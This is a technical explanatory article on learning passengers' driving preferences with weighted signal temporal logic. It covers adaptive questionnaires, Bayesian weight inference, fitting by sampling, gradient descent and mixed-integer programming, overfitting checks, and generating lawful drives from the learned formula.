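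One of their experiments shows why the choice shouldn't be left to a company. A simulated car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake and makes the impact slower. If collisions for which the car is at fault rank above those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but results in a faster impact. There are legal and moral arguments for this ranking, but the company that benefits is poorly placed to judge them.

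Passengers have a similar conflict of interest. They enjoy the smoother ride or the shorter trip, while pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk and aren't asked for their preferences. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If a system learned its order of priorities from passengers who approved of this, it could also put comfort above obeying stop signs, and the car would again roll through them.

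The priority order of the rules has to depend on circumstances. An ambulance on duty may drive against the flow of traffic, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. A regulator can write such cases into the rulebook as conditions without consulting the passenger, as legislators already do with exceptions.

This still leaves a place for the passenger's preferences. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a new rule below all existing ones never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already expresses. The learned score of the weighted formula could serve as this lowest rule, converted so that a higher score counts as a smaller violation. Lawful drives tie on every rule above it because they violate none of them, so the passenger's weights would decide between them. Those weights could be fitted to preferences alone, since they would no longer have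 to keep the pedestrian safe in a conflict. When every available drive breaks a rule, exact ties are rare, so the passenger's preferences would rarely affect the choice. Rounding the violations would create slightly more ties, but only between drives that break the same rules to nearly the same degree.

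## Choosing which drives to show people

A passenger's weights matter only when the car chooses between lawful drives, so a questionnaire should show only lawful drives. Each answer takes time and reveals little, so the choice of which pairs of drives to show the passenger matters.

### Building a question set

For their 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a hundred drives per scenario, all of which satisfied the formula. They kept fifty of the 4,950 possible pairs. They required a minimum Euclidean distance between the two signals in each pair. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences at every time step. They set the minimum by hand, at the point where the difference between two signals became hard to see.

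Euclidean distance is only a rough guide to what a passenger notices. It adds metres to metres per second, so the quantity with the largest numbers dominates. It also compares drives step by step, so two identical stops one second apart count as different.

Drives that break the formula are easy to discard, but a drive that satisfies it can still be too close to the limit. In a later study, one participant's learned weights ranked a drive fourth out of 17, yet adding a little random noise to its signal made it violate the formula. A careful engineer would discard such drives too, because a real car can't reproduce a recording exactly.

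Eight people answered the fifty questions for each scenario. For the stop sign, they answered all fifty again so that the researchers could measure their consistency. Karagulle and colleagues concluded that even fifty pairs "could be overwhelming".

In their 2024 study, participants answered at most twelve questions per scenario. Professional racing drivers recorded the drives in a simulator, with only brief instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". This produced 17 lawful drives each for the pedestrian crossing and overtaking scenarios, giving 136 possible pairs per scenario. An algorithm chose each question based on the previous answers.

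### The adaptive method

The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Karagulle and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a finite set of candidate weight valuations at random.
2. Give every candidate the same probability of being the person's own.
3. For each pair not yet shown, calculate how much the answer should reveal about which candidate is right. Show the pair with the highest value.
4. Use the answer to update the probability of every candidate by Bayes' rule.
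5. Stop if one candidate has reached a probability of 99 percent, if the question limit has been reached, or if no pairs remain. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The procedure returns the most probable candidate. According to the paper's text, meeting any one of the three stopping conditions is enough to stop, but the printed pseudocode would require all three because it joins its conditions for continuing with "or". Calculating every drive's score under every candidate in advance keeps the session fast, even for long formulas.

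The value in step 3 is the expected information gain. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain as a difference:

expected gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each candidate.

The first term is high when the algorithm can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the person would find the choice difficult, so their answer would be uncertain even if their weights were known. The best question is therefore one the person can answer easily but whose answer the algorithm can't predict.

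### One update with three candidates

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three candidates, each with probability 1/3, and three pairs to choose from. The Bradley–Terry model turns each candidate's scores into the probability that the person picks the first drive of a pair.

| Pair | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 bits |
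| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 bits |
| C | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.05 bits |

Under all three candidates, the person is likelier to pick the first drive of pair B, so the answer would reveal little. The candidates' predictions differ for pair C, but none predicts a clear preference. Pair A has by far the highest gain, so the algorithm shows it, and the person picks the first drive. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of this answer under that candidate, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.6.

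| Candidate | Before | Probability of the answer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.056 |

Candidate 3 is now unlikely. Pair C is now the best remaining question, with a gain of about 0.06 bits, because it separates the two most likely candidates better than pair B does. If the person picks the second drive in pair C, candidate 2 becomes the most likely, at 57 percent.

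An older rule, called volume removal, would have chosen pair C first, because it picks the question whose average predicted answer is closest to 50–50. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same drive twice is an optimal question under this rule. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car, with half the questions chosen by each rule. They found the information-gain questions easier and could more often tell the two options apart. They also preferred the driving that resulted from those questions. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still chooses pairs by a 50–50 rule of this kind, but its passengers are simulated, so close choices don't tire them.

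Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that ends the session when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the effort of answering it. If the minimum were 0.1 bits in the example, the session would end after pair A, with the leading candidate at only 50 percent, whereas the 99 percent rule would continue. Their rule suits a passenger with little patience, while a confidence rule makes more sense if the car will use the weights for years.

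Pair B shows how adaptive selection can miss preferences that the formula can't express. If no weights can make the second drive rank higher, all candidates predict the same answer, so the algorithm is unlikely to select the pair. This saves a question, but a passenger who does prefer the second drive, perhaps because they like to stop close to the line, may never get to say so. Asking about a few randomly chosen pairs would help reveal such preferences.

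### The bound on noisy answers

The method needs an assumption about how often people give an answer that doesn't match their own weights, which Karagulle and colleagues express as a number u between 0 and 0.5. Under every candidate, each possible answer must have a probability of at most u or at least 1 − u. Their study with people used u = 0.36, so no probability could fall between 0.36 and 0.64.

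To enforce this, they scale up the outermost weights of the formula, which widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. The smallest gap in any pair must reach ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.58, and the larger gaps grow by the same factor. If the closest pair originally differed by 0.01 and another pair by 0.2, the second gap grows to about 11.5, and the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to a contrary answer on that pair. If someone gave that answer through inattention, it would practically eliminate the right candidate.

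Karagulle and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on u. It compares the most probable candidate with the candidate that matches the largest number of the person's answers. On the questions already asked, these two agree in at least

1 − log(1 − u)/log(u)

of cases. The proof considers the worst case after L questions:

1. The best-matching candidate reproduces all L answers, but gives each one a probability of only 1 − u. The probability of the whole set of answers under this candidate is (1 − u)^L.
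2. A rival contradicts N answers, to which it gives a probability of u each, and is almost certain of the others. Its probability for the whole set is about u^N.
3. The rival can win only if u^N is at least (1 − u)^L, so N can be at most L × log(1 − u)/log(u).

For u = 0.36, the guaranteed agreement is about 0.56. After twelve questions, a candidate with five wrong answers can beat one with none, since 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.0060 is more than 0.64¹² ≈ 0.0047. A smaller u gives a stronger guarantee, about 0.95 for u = 0.1.

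The proof assumes that some candidate matches every answer, although the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the best candidate matches eleven of twelve answers, giving each a probability of 0.64, and gives the twelfth a probability of 0.001. A rival that gives the first eleven answers a probability of 0.36 each and is almost certain of the twelfth still scores higher, even though it disagrees with the best candidate on every question. People who contradict themselves can create this situation. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't cover questions that the person hasn't answered.

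The theory of question selection has a similar gap. The algorithm picks the best next question without planning further ahead. If people always answered according to their weights, this strategy would be provably close to optimal. Karagulle and colleagues say the proof doesn't carry over to noisy answers under their model, although a weaker guarantee would hold if the algorithm could repeat questions.

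### Tests with simulated people

Karagulle and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose answers came from a randomly chosen weight valuation. In the first test, the correct valuation was among the candidates, the answers had no noise, and the number of questions was unlimited. The table shows how many questions 100 runs needed to reach 99 percent confidence.

| Scenario | Choice of questions | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs ending on the correct weights |
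|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | information gain | 10 | 18.1 | 29.8 | 98% |
| Pedestrian | random | 25.5 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 98% |
| Overtaking | information gain | 10 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Overtaking | random | 24 | 26.1 | 12.7 | 100% |

Choosing questions by information gain shortened the typical session by more than half. In the pedestrian scenario, a few very long runs raised the mean well above the median. A limit of twelve questions would cut those runs short.

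The second test varied u, with a limit of 20 questions. When u was small, the chosen candidate matched almost every answer already given but did poorly on the remaining pairs. A single contrary answer then rules a candidate out, and the surviving candidates have nearly equal probabilities, so the choice between them is arbitrary. This means the guarantee is strongest when u is small, which is also when the method generalizes worst. The method worked best with u between 0.32 and 0.46, where it found the correct weights in fewer than twelve questions.

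The third test added noise by having simulated people sometimes answer at random, mostly on pairs where their preference was weak. With u = 0.4 and at most twelve questions, the method still found the correct weights in 96 percent of the pedestrian runs and 97 percent of the overtaking runs. In the other runs, the chosen candidate agreed with the correct one on at least 91.7 percent of the questions asked, but on as few as 79.5 percent of all pairs. The test did not include people who answer easy questions wrongly, the mistake that does the most damage under this model.

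In the fourth test, the correct weights were not among the candidates. This is the realistic case, since a random sample will almost never contain a person's exact weights.

| Scenario | Questions asked, mean | Agreement on questions asked | Agreement on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 13.4 | 95.3% | 88.2% |
| Overtaking | 10.9 | 97.6% | 82.9% |

The limit was 20 questions, so many of these runs must have stopped early, with 99 percent confidence in a candidate that was certainly wrong. The confidence level only measures how likely a candidate is compared with the others, assuming one of them is right. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that random sampling is limited in its ability to find the weights that match the most answers.

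All four tests also assume that people's preferences follow the weighted formula. Only a study with people can test that.

### The simulator study

Eleven people took part, with an average age of about 30. They sat in the driver's seat of a simulator with a 250-degree projection and watched the two drives of each pair one after the other, replaying them as often as they wanted. Each scenario took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases, each consisting of one person in one scenario.

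The simulator's motion platform was on when the racing drivers recorded the drives but off when participants watched them. The pedestrian formula scores acceleration and jerk, which passengers normally feel, so participants had to judge both by eye.

On average, the learned weights reproduced 94 percent of the answers used to learn them. Each participant then answered three validation questions, which compared the drive their weights ranked highest with the lowest-ranked drive, the middle-ranked one and a randomly chosen one. The learned weights predicted 79 percent of these answers, or 50 of 63 across 21 cases.

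| Cases | Number | Validation answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reached 99 percent | 17 | 44 of 51 (86%) |
| Confidence stayed below 99 percent | 4 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| All | 21 | 50 of 63 (79%) |

In the four cases with low confidence, the weights did no better than chance. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that if confidence stays low, the car should keep its default style or ask more questions.

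For 12 of the 21 cases, the weights predicted all three validation answers. Guessing would do this in about one case out of eight, or 2.6 of 21, so the method learned something about what people like. It is less clear how much of what it learned was specific to each person. Every validation question included the top-ranked drive, and almost everyone may rank certain drives above others. Karagulle and colleagues don't report how well the unweighted formula, or another participant's weights, would have predicted the same answers. That comparison would show whether personalization helped.

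Testing the top-ranked drive makes sense if the car will only ever use its best option. But three questions reveal little about the rest of the ranking, and a car that computes new drives needs scores that are also right for drives nobody has compared.

Question logs from six participants in the pedestrian scenario show that the algorithm paired drives 2 and 10 for three of them, always in the first half of the session, and never paired drives 0 and 2. The Euclidean distance is 168.67 for the first pair and 78.75 for the second, so the algorithm avoided the more similar pair without any distance threshold.

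Even so, the learned weights ranked these similar drives far apart. One participant's weights ranked drive 0 second and drive 2 eleventh, while another's ranked drive 2 fifth and drive 0 thirteenth. Karagulle and colleagues take this as evidence that the logic captures distinctions that Euclidean distance misses. The gap could also be a side effect of fitting the weights to other pairs, since none of the six participants compared the two drives directly. Asking participants to compare them would be an easy way to check.

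### Inconsistent and changing answers

People don't always give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports studies in which people faced the same moral dilemmas repeatedly. In one study, only 5 of 52 participants were consistent on every repeated case. On the controversial cases, individual consistency ranged from 50 to 100 percent. Choices between drives may be more or less stable than moral ones, but perfect consistency would be surprising. Somebody who gives their usual answer nine times out of ten has only a 28 percent chance of giving it on all of twelve questions.

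The fixed questionnaire could measure how consistently people answered because it repeated the questions. The adaptive method can't, because it removes each pair after showing it. Repeating two or three early questions at the end would make this possible, but the session would be longer or include fewer new pairs.

Karagulle and colleagues expected frequent replays to be a sign of hesitant participants, but the results were inconclusive. In the pedestrian scenario, one participant asked for no replays and another asked for five, but the learned weights matched every answer from both.

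Preferences can also change after the session. A passenger who is late may accept harder braking than usual, and one who feels sick may want a gentler ride. Mo and colleagues model how motion sickness builds up during the trip, but they assume that the underlying preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. They note that handling changing preferences would require either modeling the change or giving older comparisons less weight. In the example with three candidates, one could count an old answer as half an answer by taking the square root of its probabilities. Candidate 3 would then have a probability of 15 percent instead of 6, and newer answers could raise it more easily.

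Another option is to keep collecting feedback while the car drives. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* supports using the driver's interventions, which show what they want from the automated system. This feedback would reflect changes in the driver's preferences. However, an intervention doesn't compare two complete drives, so learning from interventions would require a different model of how people choose.

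### What a yes-or-no choice hides

A choice between two drives shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replace the choice with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other. Their model scores each option by a weighted sum of features. A plain choice excludes all weights on one side of a boundary, while a slider position between the extremes also specifies how large the difference in scores must be. They prove that, with noise-free answers to the same questions, the worst possible error is never larger with the slider than with plain choices. The slider also led to better learning in a driving simulation and in two studies with a real robot.

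People use sliders differently, though. One person may move the slider to the end for a modest preference, while another saves the end for extreme cases, so the system also has to learn each person's scale.

A simpler addition is an "about equal" button, which reduced wrong answers in simulations by Bıyık and colleagues. The 2024 driving study had no such option, so a participant with no preference still had to pick a drive. The bound u makes this worse because it requires every candidate to favour one drive in each pair. When two candidates predict opposite answers, even a guess on the closest pair multiplies the odds between them by at least 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Eight such guesses favouring the same candidate would produce 99 percent confidence against the other.

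## Fitting the weights to the answers

An adaptive session picks the best of the weight valuations the algorithm drew at the start. A researcher who already has a set of answers can instead search all possible weights for the best match. Karagulle and colleagues (2023) first state the ideal result, in which the preferred drive scores higher in every pair. Sometimes no weights achieve this, because the person contradicted themselves or wanted something the formula can't express. The goal is then to put as many pairs as possible in the right order. Every answer counts equally, even if the person was guessing.

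### A problem with three answers

Suppose a formula uses "and" to join a clause about the distance to a pedestrian with a clause about jerk, and someone has compared three pairs of lawful drives. The table gives each drive's distance margin and jerk margin, in that order. Only the ratio of the jerk weight to the distance weight affects the ranking, so each answer sets a condition on that ratio.

| Answer | Preferred drive | Other drive | Ratio needed |
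|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 20) | above 2 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (6, 1) | below 4 |
| 3 | (10, 1) | (5, 9) | above 5 |

No ratio is both below 4 and above 5, so the weights can match at most two of the answers. A ratio between 2 and 4 matches answers 1 and 2, and a ratio above 5 matches answers 1 and 3. Any other ratio matches only one answer. The person has not contradicted themselves, because they may give up some distance for a smoother ride in one case and not in another. One weight per clause can't express both choices.

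As the ratio rises, the number of matches goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and up to 2 again. It stays constant between these jumps, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't show which direction would improve the fit. The two best ranges also have the same number of matches, so we can't use it to choose between them, although they rank some drives differently. Real formulas have the same problems with many more weights.

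### Why weights up to 1 are enough

Weights can be any positive numbers, so a search needs some limit. Rescaling the weights of the four-step example to at most 1 left the order of the drives unchanged, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that this works for any formula. Starting with the innermost operators, they divide each operator's weights by the largest one and multiply the weights that apply to its result by that largest weight, which keeps the score the same. The outermost weights don't need this adjustment, because dividing them scales every drive's score by the same factor. The limit excludes no ranking, because weights of 1 and 0.01 still give a ratio of 100.

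### Random sampling

The simplest solver draws many random valuations, with each weight uniform between 0 and 1, and returns the one that matches the most training answers. Karagulle and colleagues drew 1,000 valuations for each training set. They also looked for valuations that separate the two scores in a pair by more than 5 percent of the range of all scores. The solver works without this gap, but they expect a controller built from well-separated scores to reflect the preferences more reliably.

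In the example with three answers, one draw in eight has a ratio between 2 and 4, and one in ten has a ratio above 5, so a few dozen draws almost always include a best match. The chance that one weight is more than r times another is 1/(2r), so only one draw in 200 has a ratio above 100. If someone's answers required ratios above 10 in four separate pairs of weights, only one draw in 160,000 would qualify, and 1,000 draws would almost certainly include none that do. Drawing the logarithms of the weights uniformly would make such ratios more common, but sampling still couldn't show that no better weights exist.

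### Gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A count of matches has no useful slope, so Karagulle and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss. For each pair, the loss is

1 / (1 + exp(M × (gap − ε))),

where the gap is the preferred drive's score minus the other drive's score. With a large M, the loss is close to 0 when the gap exceeds ε and close to 1 when it doesn't. They set ε to 0.01, so a tie counts as a mistake. A second term discourages the weights from growing, and smooth functions replace the minimum and maximum.

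This loss can still be almost flat at weights that get an answer wrong. With both weights at 1, the drives in answer 1 score 1 and 2, so the gap is −1. If M is 100, the loss differs from 1 by about e⁻¹⁰¹, and its slope is practically zero. Gradient descent therefore barely changes the jerk weight, although raising it enough would match the answer. A smaller M restores the slope but makes the loss a poorer substitute for the count. Karagulle and colleagues also started from several points, which helps when some of them lie near a good solution. They used ten sets of random weights and the unweighted formula.

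The learning rate of 0.00001 may have contributed to the slow progress. The optimizer, Adam, usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so moving a weight from 0.5 to 1 would take around 50,000 steps. Starting from the best random sample did not improve the results significantly.

### An exact method

Neither of these solvers guarantees the best match. In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which software can prove that a solution is optimal. A MILP allows only sums, but the score multiplies unknown weights by each other. Two changes to the formula, called structural pruning and the log-transform, remove these products.

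Their example requires a signal s to lie between 0 and 5 at some step from 3 to 5: ◇[3,5](s ≥ 0 ∧ 5 − s ≥ 0). The signal is (5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2), starting at step 0. Let a and b be the weights of the two parts of the "and", and u₃, u₄ and u₅ the weights of the three steps.

| Step | s | 5 − s | Smaller of the two | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 6 | −1 | u₃ × min(−a, 6b) |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | u₄ × min(4a, b) |
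| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | u₅ × min(2a, 3b) |

The score is the maximum of the last column. For any positive weights, the entries for steps 4 and 5 are positive and the entry for step 3 is negative, so step 3 can never determine the score. Structural pruning removes step 3 and its weight u₃.

Pruning has to remove the whole branch for step 3. If it deleted only the negative number and kept 6b, step 3 would appear to satisfy the condition, and with all weights at 1 the score would be 6 instead of 2. The algorithm therefore works inward from the outermost operator, and at each operator it deletes every part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula.

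The log-transform then replaces each weight with its logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change which number is largest or smallest. If capital letters stand for the base-2 logarithms of the weights, the logarithm of the score is

max(U₄ + min(2 + A, B), U₅ + min(1 + A, 1.58 + B)).

The numbers 2, 1 and 1.58 are the logarithms of the signal values 4, 2 and 3, which the researcher can calculate in advance. Suppose a and u₅ are 0.5, and b and u₄ are 1. Then A and U₅ are −1, and B and U₄ are 0, so the formula gives max(0 + min(1, 0), −1 + min(0, 1.58)) = max(0, −1) = 0. The score is therefore 2⁰ = 1, as direct multiplication also gives.

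Pruning must come before taking logarithms because a negative number has no real logarithm. Without pruning, the method would work only for drives that satisfy every predicate at every step the formula examines, which would exclude most rules with an "eventually", such as coming to a stop at some point. After pruning, all values have the same sign. If a drive violates the formula, they are negative, so the method takes the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. The method must first move every "not" down to the predicates, as with the smooth underestimates of robustness.

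Boolean signals in driving formulas also have infinite values. Pruning removes any −∞ for a lawful drive. An engineer can drop a +∞ from an "and" or an "always" because it is never the smallest value there.

The rest of the encoding uses variables that can only be 0 or 1. Some record which part sets each minimum or maximum. Each answer also has a variable that can be 1 only if the preferred drive has the higher score, and the solver maximizes the number of answers whose variable equals 1. Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning and logarithms leave the best solution unchanged.

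If the MILP solver finishes, it has proved that no other weights match more answers. In the example with three answers, it would return weights that match two and prove that no weights match all three. After random sampling, an answer may be unmatched because the person was inconsistent, the formula is too inflexible, or the search missed better weights. A solver that finishes rules out the last cause. But the time it needs can grow very quickly with the number of drives and time steps, so it may not finish.

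### The eight-person pilot

Karagulle and colleagues tested sampling and gradient descent on the eight participants' answers to the 2023 questionnaire. For each scenario, they randomly split each participant's fifty answers into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They compared both methods with the two ordinary learners that often ranked unlawful drives above lawful ones in the safety test. The table gives the average share of answers that each method predicted correctly.

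| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | not run | not run |
| Bradley–Terry on features | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Learning Driving Preferences Under Signal Temporal Logic Rules omits gradient descent for the crossing because it converged too slowly on that more complex formula. Gradient descent's reported stop-sign accuracy may also be too high, because the paper gives the best pair of training and test accuracies from the eleven starts. If test accuracy influenced that choice, the method would probably do worse on new answers.

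The differences between the other methods are small. At the stop sign, sampling's lead over the support vector machine is about 4 of 1,200 test predictions, and these predictions reuse the same 400 answers. At the crossing, its lead of 2.7 points is less than half an answer per 15-answer test. The averages have no measure of variation between participants, so it is hard to say whether the lead would hold for other people. The results do suggest that the weighted formula can guarantee that lawful drives rank above unlawful ones while predicting preferences at least as accurately as the alternatives.

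Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any method can be. At the stop sign, all methods did worse on the test answers of participants who were less consistent between the two rounds of questions. If someone gives the same answer twice on 70 percent of the pairs and is equally reliable on all of them, they give their usual answer about 82 percent of the time. Even a perfect model would then predict only about 82 percent of their answers, so an average accuracy of 77 percent might leave little room for improvement.

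Karagulle and colleagues report that sampling improved on the unweighted formula, but they plot this comparison for only four of the eight participants and leave it out of the averages.

### Formula 1 and robot experiments

The 2025 paper tests the MILP solver on Formula 1 races, using the cars' finishing order in place of a person's preferences. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the solver but not about how people want to be driven.

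Karagulle and colleagues used a solver to fit the weights to the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza, then used the weights to predict the order in 2025. The formula uses "and" to join clauses about completed laps, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. A reduced version omits lap times. They started the solver from the best of 10,000 random samples and stopped it after four hours. For comparison, they ran random sampling 1,000 times, with 10,000 draws each. Accuracy is the share of all pairs of cars that the weights put in the right order.

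| Formula | Cars | Sampling, training | Sampling, test | MILP, training | MILP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Reduced | finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| Full | all | 81.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Reduced | all | 81.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The MILP solver fitted the training races better than sampling in every row, by 4 to 9 points, but it was not reliably more accurate on the new race. Among finishers, the solver was 0.8 points less accurate than the average sampling run, a difference of one or two pairs of cars. With all cars included, it did better than sampling on the full formula but overfitted badly on the reduced one, where its weights reflected chance patterns in the training races that did not recur.

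With all cars included, the results of the sampling runs had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on the training races but about 10 points on the test race. Weights that fit the training races almost equally well therefore made very different predictions. The same problem arose in the example with three answers, where two ranges of weights had the same count. With only one test race, the MILP solver's 85.3 percent is well within the range that sampling reached by luck.

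The table also suggests that the solver did not find the best weights for the full formula. If every car satisfies the clause, the lap-time weight can be made so large that the clause never sets the score, and the full formula then works like the reduced one. Its best training accuracy should therefore be at least as high as the reduced formula's, but it was lower both times. The time limit may have stopped the search too early, or the penalty that Karagulle and colleagues added against overfitting may have ruled out such weights. They acknowledge that a solver with a time limit does not guarantee an optimal result.

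In the same paper's robot experiment, flipping one of the five answers visibly changed the robot's path. This supports Karagulle and colleagues' claim that the method responds to small changes in preference, but it also means that one careless answer can change what the robot does. Neither experiment used passengers' answers, so it is still unknown whether the exact solver would predict them better than random sampling did in the pilot.

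### Detecting overfitting

A high match with the training answers is weak evidence on its own. Suppose somebody answered 35 questions by flipping a coin. The best of 1,000 unrelated sets of guesses would typically match about 27 of the answers, or 77 percent. Sampling random weights would match fewer by chance, because different weights in the same formula often produce similar rankings. Even so, the stop-sign training accuracy of 81.2 percent is less impressive than it looks. A MILP solver considers all weights and can fit chance patterns even more closely than sampling.

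The formulas also have many weights. If a ten-second drive has a measurement every tenth of a second, each "always" or "eventually" that covers it has about a hundred weights, while each pilot participant supplied 35 training answers. A researcher can check for overfitting in several ways:

- Keep some answers out of the fitting and compare the accuracy on them with the training accuracy. If a drive appears in several pairs, keep all of those pairs out together.
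- Replace the training answers with coin flips and fit the weights again. The resulting accuracy shows how much the solver can match by chance.
- Predict the held-back answers with equal weights and with another participant's weights. If these do as well, the fitting has learned little about the individual.
- Remove one answer at a time, refit, and see whether the top-ranked drive changes.

Karagulle and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty or a more representative formula as remedies. Another remedy is to learn fewer weights. Their 2023 formulation lets an engineer fix some weights in advance, and the time steps within each second could share a weight. This would limit what the formula can express, but 35 answers are unlikely to reveal a preference about individual tenths of a second.

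### Reading learned weights

Even weights that predict well are easy to misread, because rescaling can change individual weights without changing any score. An engineer should compare weights within one operator, or compare the base weights, which Karagulle and colleagues (2026) define as the products of the weights along each path.

Some weights also have no effect on the scores of the training drives. In the pruning example, u₃ could have any positive value without changing the score. If the same is true for every drive in the questionnaire, the weight's learned value is arbitrary and gives no information about the person. A simple test is to change the weight and check whether any pair switches order.

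The effect of a large weight depends on both the operator and the sign of the values it multiplies.

| Operator | Parts satisfied | Parts violated |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | a large weight makes the part less likely to set the score | a large weight makes it more likely |
| "or", "eventually" | a large weight makes the part more likely to set the score | a large weight makes it less likely |

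Mehdipour and colleagues' weighting avoids this reversal, but it is harder to fit. It multiplies the satisfied parts of an "and" by 1 − w, and log(1 − w) is not a linear function of log(w). The log-transform would no longer produce a linear problem, so the fitting would need another method.

The reversal can make the Formula 1 results confusing. For finishers, Karagulle and colleagues list starting position as the most important part of the formula, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and completed laps. They don't explain how they derived this order from the weights. If they ranked the clauses from largest weight to smallest, the order could be misleading for cars that satisfied every clause, because a large weight makes a satisfied clause less likely to set the score.

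A safer way to interpret the weights is to find out which clause sets each drive's score. An engineer might report that the distance to the pedestrian set the score in 12 of 17 drives and jerk in the other five. This takes the margins into account as well as the weights, and a passenger can understand it without knowing the logic. The engineer can leave out clauses that never set a score. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, also filter out predicates when they describe a robot's behaviour with a weighted formula, because existing methods typically produce wordy and inconsistent explanations.

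## Producing a drive from the learned formula

The fitted weights can rank existing drives, but a car on the road needs a new drive that starts from its current position and speed. In controller synthesis, an optimizer searches the drives the car could perform for the one with the highest weighted robustness. A model of the car's motion defines which drives are possible by calculating each position and speed from the previous ones and the control inputs (acceleration and steering).

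### Why the highest-scoring drive is lawful

If the car can perform at least one drive with plain robustness above zero, that drive's weighted score is also positive, because positive weights don't change the sign of a score. The drive with the highest weighted score must then have a positive score too, so by soundness it satisfies the formula. This holds for any positive weights, including badly fitted ones.

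The drive produced from the formula must score strictly above zero, which a stop rule with the plain clause v = 0 doesn't allow. The Boolean signal solves this for recorded drives, but it uses infinite values, which an optimizer can't calculate with. An engineer can instead add a variable that may equal 1 only at time steps where the speed is zero, and require it to be 1 during the stop.

Any drive with a positive exact score is lawful, so a solver that runs out of time before reaching the maximum score may still return a lawful drive, though one that suits the passenger less well. If the solver finds no positive score, a strictly lawful drive may still exist unless it completed the search.

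### Minimum and maximum as integer constraints

Fitting computes the weights from known drives. To produce a drive, the solver holds those weights fixed and searches for the drive. Multiplying an unknown margin by a known weight is a linear operation, so the problem no longer needs logarithms. Only the minimum and maximum still need special treatment.

For an "and", the solver uses a variable r for the score and requires r ≤ w₁r₁ and r ≤ w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the parts. Because it is maximizing, it raises r until r equals the smaller product. For an "or", r has to stay below only one of the products. Each part therefore gets a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and the constraints become

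r ≤ wᵢrᵢ + M(1 − zᵢ), with at least one zᵢ equal to 1,

where M is a large number. Suppose an "eventually" covers three steps with weighted scores of 1, 4 and 2, and M is 100. If only z₂ is 1, the upper limits on r are 101, 4 and 102, so r can reach 4, the correct maximum. If only z₁ is 1, r can't exceed 1. The solver therefore chooses z₂. M must be large enough: with M = 2, the limits for the correct choice would be 3, 4 and 4, and the score would wrongly stop at 3.

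*A Flexible and Efficient Temporal Logic Tool for Python* (Cardona, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTeLo, a program that automates this translation. It reads a formula typed as text, splits it into operators and predicates, and produces constraints for the commercial solver Gurobi. The user adds equations of motion, which must be linear, and chooses the objective. In one example, the objective combines robustness with penalties for using the controls and for moving away from zero. The penalties changed the trajectory, but it still satisfied the formula.

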